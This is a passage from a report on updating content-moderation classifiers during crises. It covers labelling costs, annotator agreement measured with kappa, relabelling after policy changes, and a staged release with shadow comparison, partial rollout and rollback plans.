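Full retraining can correct many errors at once, but it needs far more labels. At a minute each, 30,000 labels take 500 hours, or about four days for 20 people who each label for six hours a day. Training and testing add more time. Anthropic's rewritten biology classifier for Fable 5 arrived about two months after the model's release. A retrained classifier may also give the same post a different score, so the company must recalibrate it before reusing any threshold.

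### Labelling under pressure

Every method except a simple word list or bank entry depends on people labelling many posts correctly, often under a rule that is only days old. Labellers disagree even in calm conditions. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) found that volunteer Reddit moderators disagreed about one case in seven, often because the poster's intention was unclear. Almost half of the disputed cases involved an automated decision.

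Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two reviewers agree on 90% of posts and each labels 10% of them harmful. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so κ, which corrects for chance, is only 0.44. Majumdar and colleagues' annotators reached 0.81 with a published policy and no emergency. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Arab annotators reviewed posts that Facebook had deleted during the Palestine-Israel conflict and judged most of the deletions to be wrong. Although the annotators shared a language and culture, their κ was only 0.37 when they used their personal opinions instead of Facebook's rules.

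When reviewers keep disagreeing about the same kind of post, the rule is probably unclear, and more training on their labels would only teach the classifier to be inconsistent. The company should send those posts to the people who write the policy and leave them out of the training data until the policy writers decide how to treat them. Two people should independently label the other training examples, or at least a sample of them. Both can still be wrong when they agree, as the Colombian cartoon shows.

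Finding people who understand the language can be the hardest part. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), an interview study, reports that one company had Kenyan moderators label Swahili dialects they did not understand. Researchers who work on Maghrebi Arabic said that language-identification tools often confuse Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share much of their script, so a post can be sent to the wrong reviewer. Another interviewee recalled that one company had only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring. A company can't recruit and train speakers on the first day of a war, so it needs a list of people to call for the languages most at risk. Reviewers also need an "I don't understand this" option, because a forced guess can't be told apart from an informed label.

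When a rule changes, some old labels become wrong. In Xiaohongshu's test, one policy change altered the labels of 10,000 of 50,000 posts. If the same share of its 40,000-case library changed, people would have to relabel 8,000 cases, which would take about 133 hours at a minute each. Meta's rule on hostage videos changed twice within six weeks in 2023, so a classifier trained on all the decisions from that period would have learned contradictory answers. Storing the date and the version of the rule with every label lets a company find the outdated ones.

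### Checking an update before release

How much checking an update needs depends on what it can do. A new word in the rules that only sends posts to reviewers can go live after a test on 100 posts. A retrained classifier that removes posts by itself should go through every step below.

The company starts with three sets of labelled posts that it has kept out of training: posts about the new event, ordinary traffic from before it, and harmless crisis messages. The event set shows whether the update fixes the problem, and the ordinary set shows whether it damages anything else. The harmless set should contain difficult cases, such as eyewitness footage, a post that quotes a threat to condemn it, and a nurse's question about nerve gas. Majumdar and colleagues used 1,000 posts from verified organisations as their safe set, and none of the models flagged any of them, so the set could not distinguish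 a cautious model from one that flags too much.

Their method of finding harmful posts that were missed is more useful. They took 1,000 unflagged posts that closely resembled flagged ones, and 34.6% broke the rules, compared with 2.7% of random posts. A company can build part of its event set this way.

When the company edits the policy text, it should also run the unchanged prompt several times to measure random variation, then test the new prompt on posts the edit should affect and posts it should not. *Jev-Guard* (2026) uses a similar approach, changing the rules given to a frozen model to see whether each edit produces the intended decisions. To pass, any update should have to improve results on the event, whereas the test in *Regime-Conditional Verification* only limited how much results could worsen.

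Next, the old and new versions both score every live post, but only the old version's scores determine what happens to it. Reviewers then label samples of the posts on which the two versions disagree, since either version would treat the other posts the same way. In this invented example, they label 400 posts that only the old version flags and 400 that only the new version flags.

| Flagged by | Posts per day | Harmful in the sample | Effect of switching to the new version |
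|---|---:|---:|---|
| New version only | 9,000 | 60% | 5,400 more harmful posts caught, 3,600 more wrongful flags |
| Old version only | 3,000 | 30% | 900 more harmful posts missed, 2,100 fewer wrongful flags |

Switching would catch 4,500 more harmful posts a day and add 1,500 wrongful flags. Switching is worthwhile unless a wrongful removal is more than three times as bad as a miss. The comparison takes only 800 labels, but it can't reveal harm that both versions miss. Reviewers should not know which version flagged a post, and the company should repeat the comparison for each language that the event affects.

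The new version then starts acting on a small share of posts. If it wrongly removes 3% of a million posts a day, a full release would cause 30,000 wrongful removals on the first day, while a release to 5% of posts would cause 1,500. If the company chooses the 5% at random, it can fairly compare audits and appeals between the two versions. It can also have the new version send posts to reviewers for a day before letting it remove posts automatically.

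Before the release, the company decides which results will make it switch back to the old version, for example if the share of removals that are wrong is ten percentage points higher than it was under that version. It keeps the old model together with its threshold, policy text and word list, because an old model with a new threshold is another untested system. Someone on duty at night must have the authority to switch. The company must also record which version caused each action, so that it can reverse a faulty version's wrongful removals and strikes.
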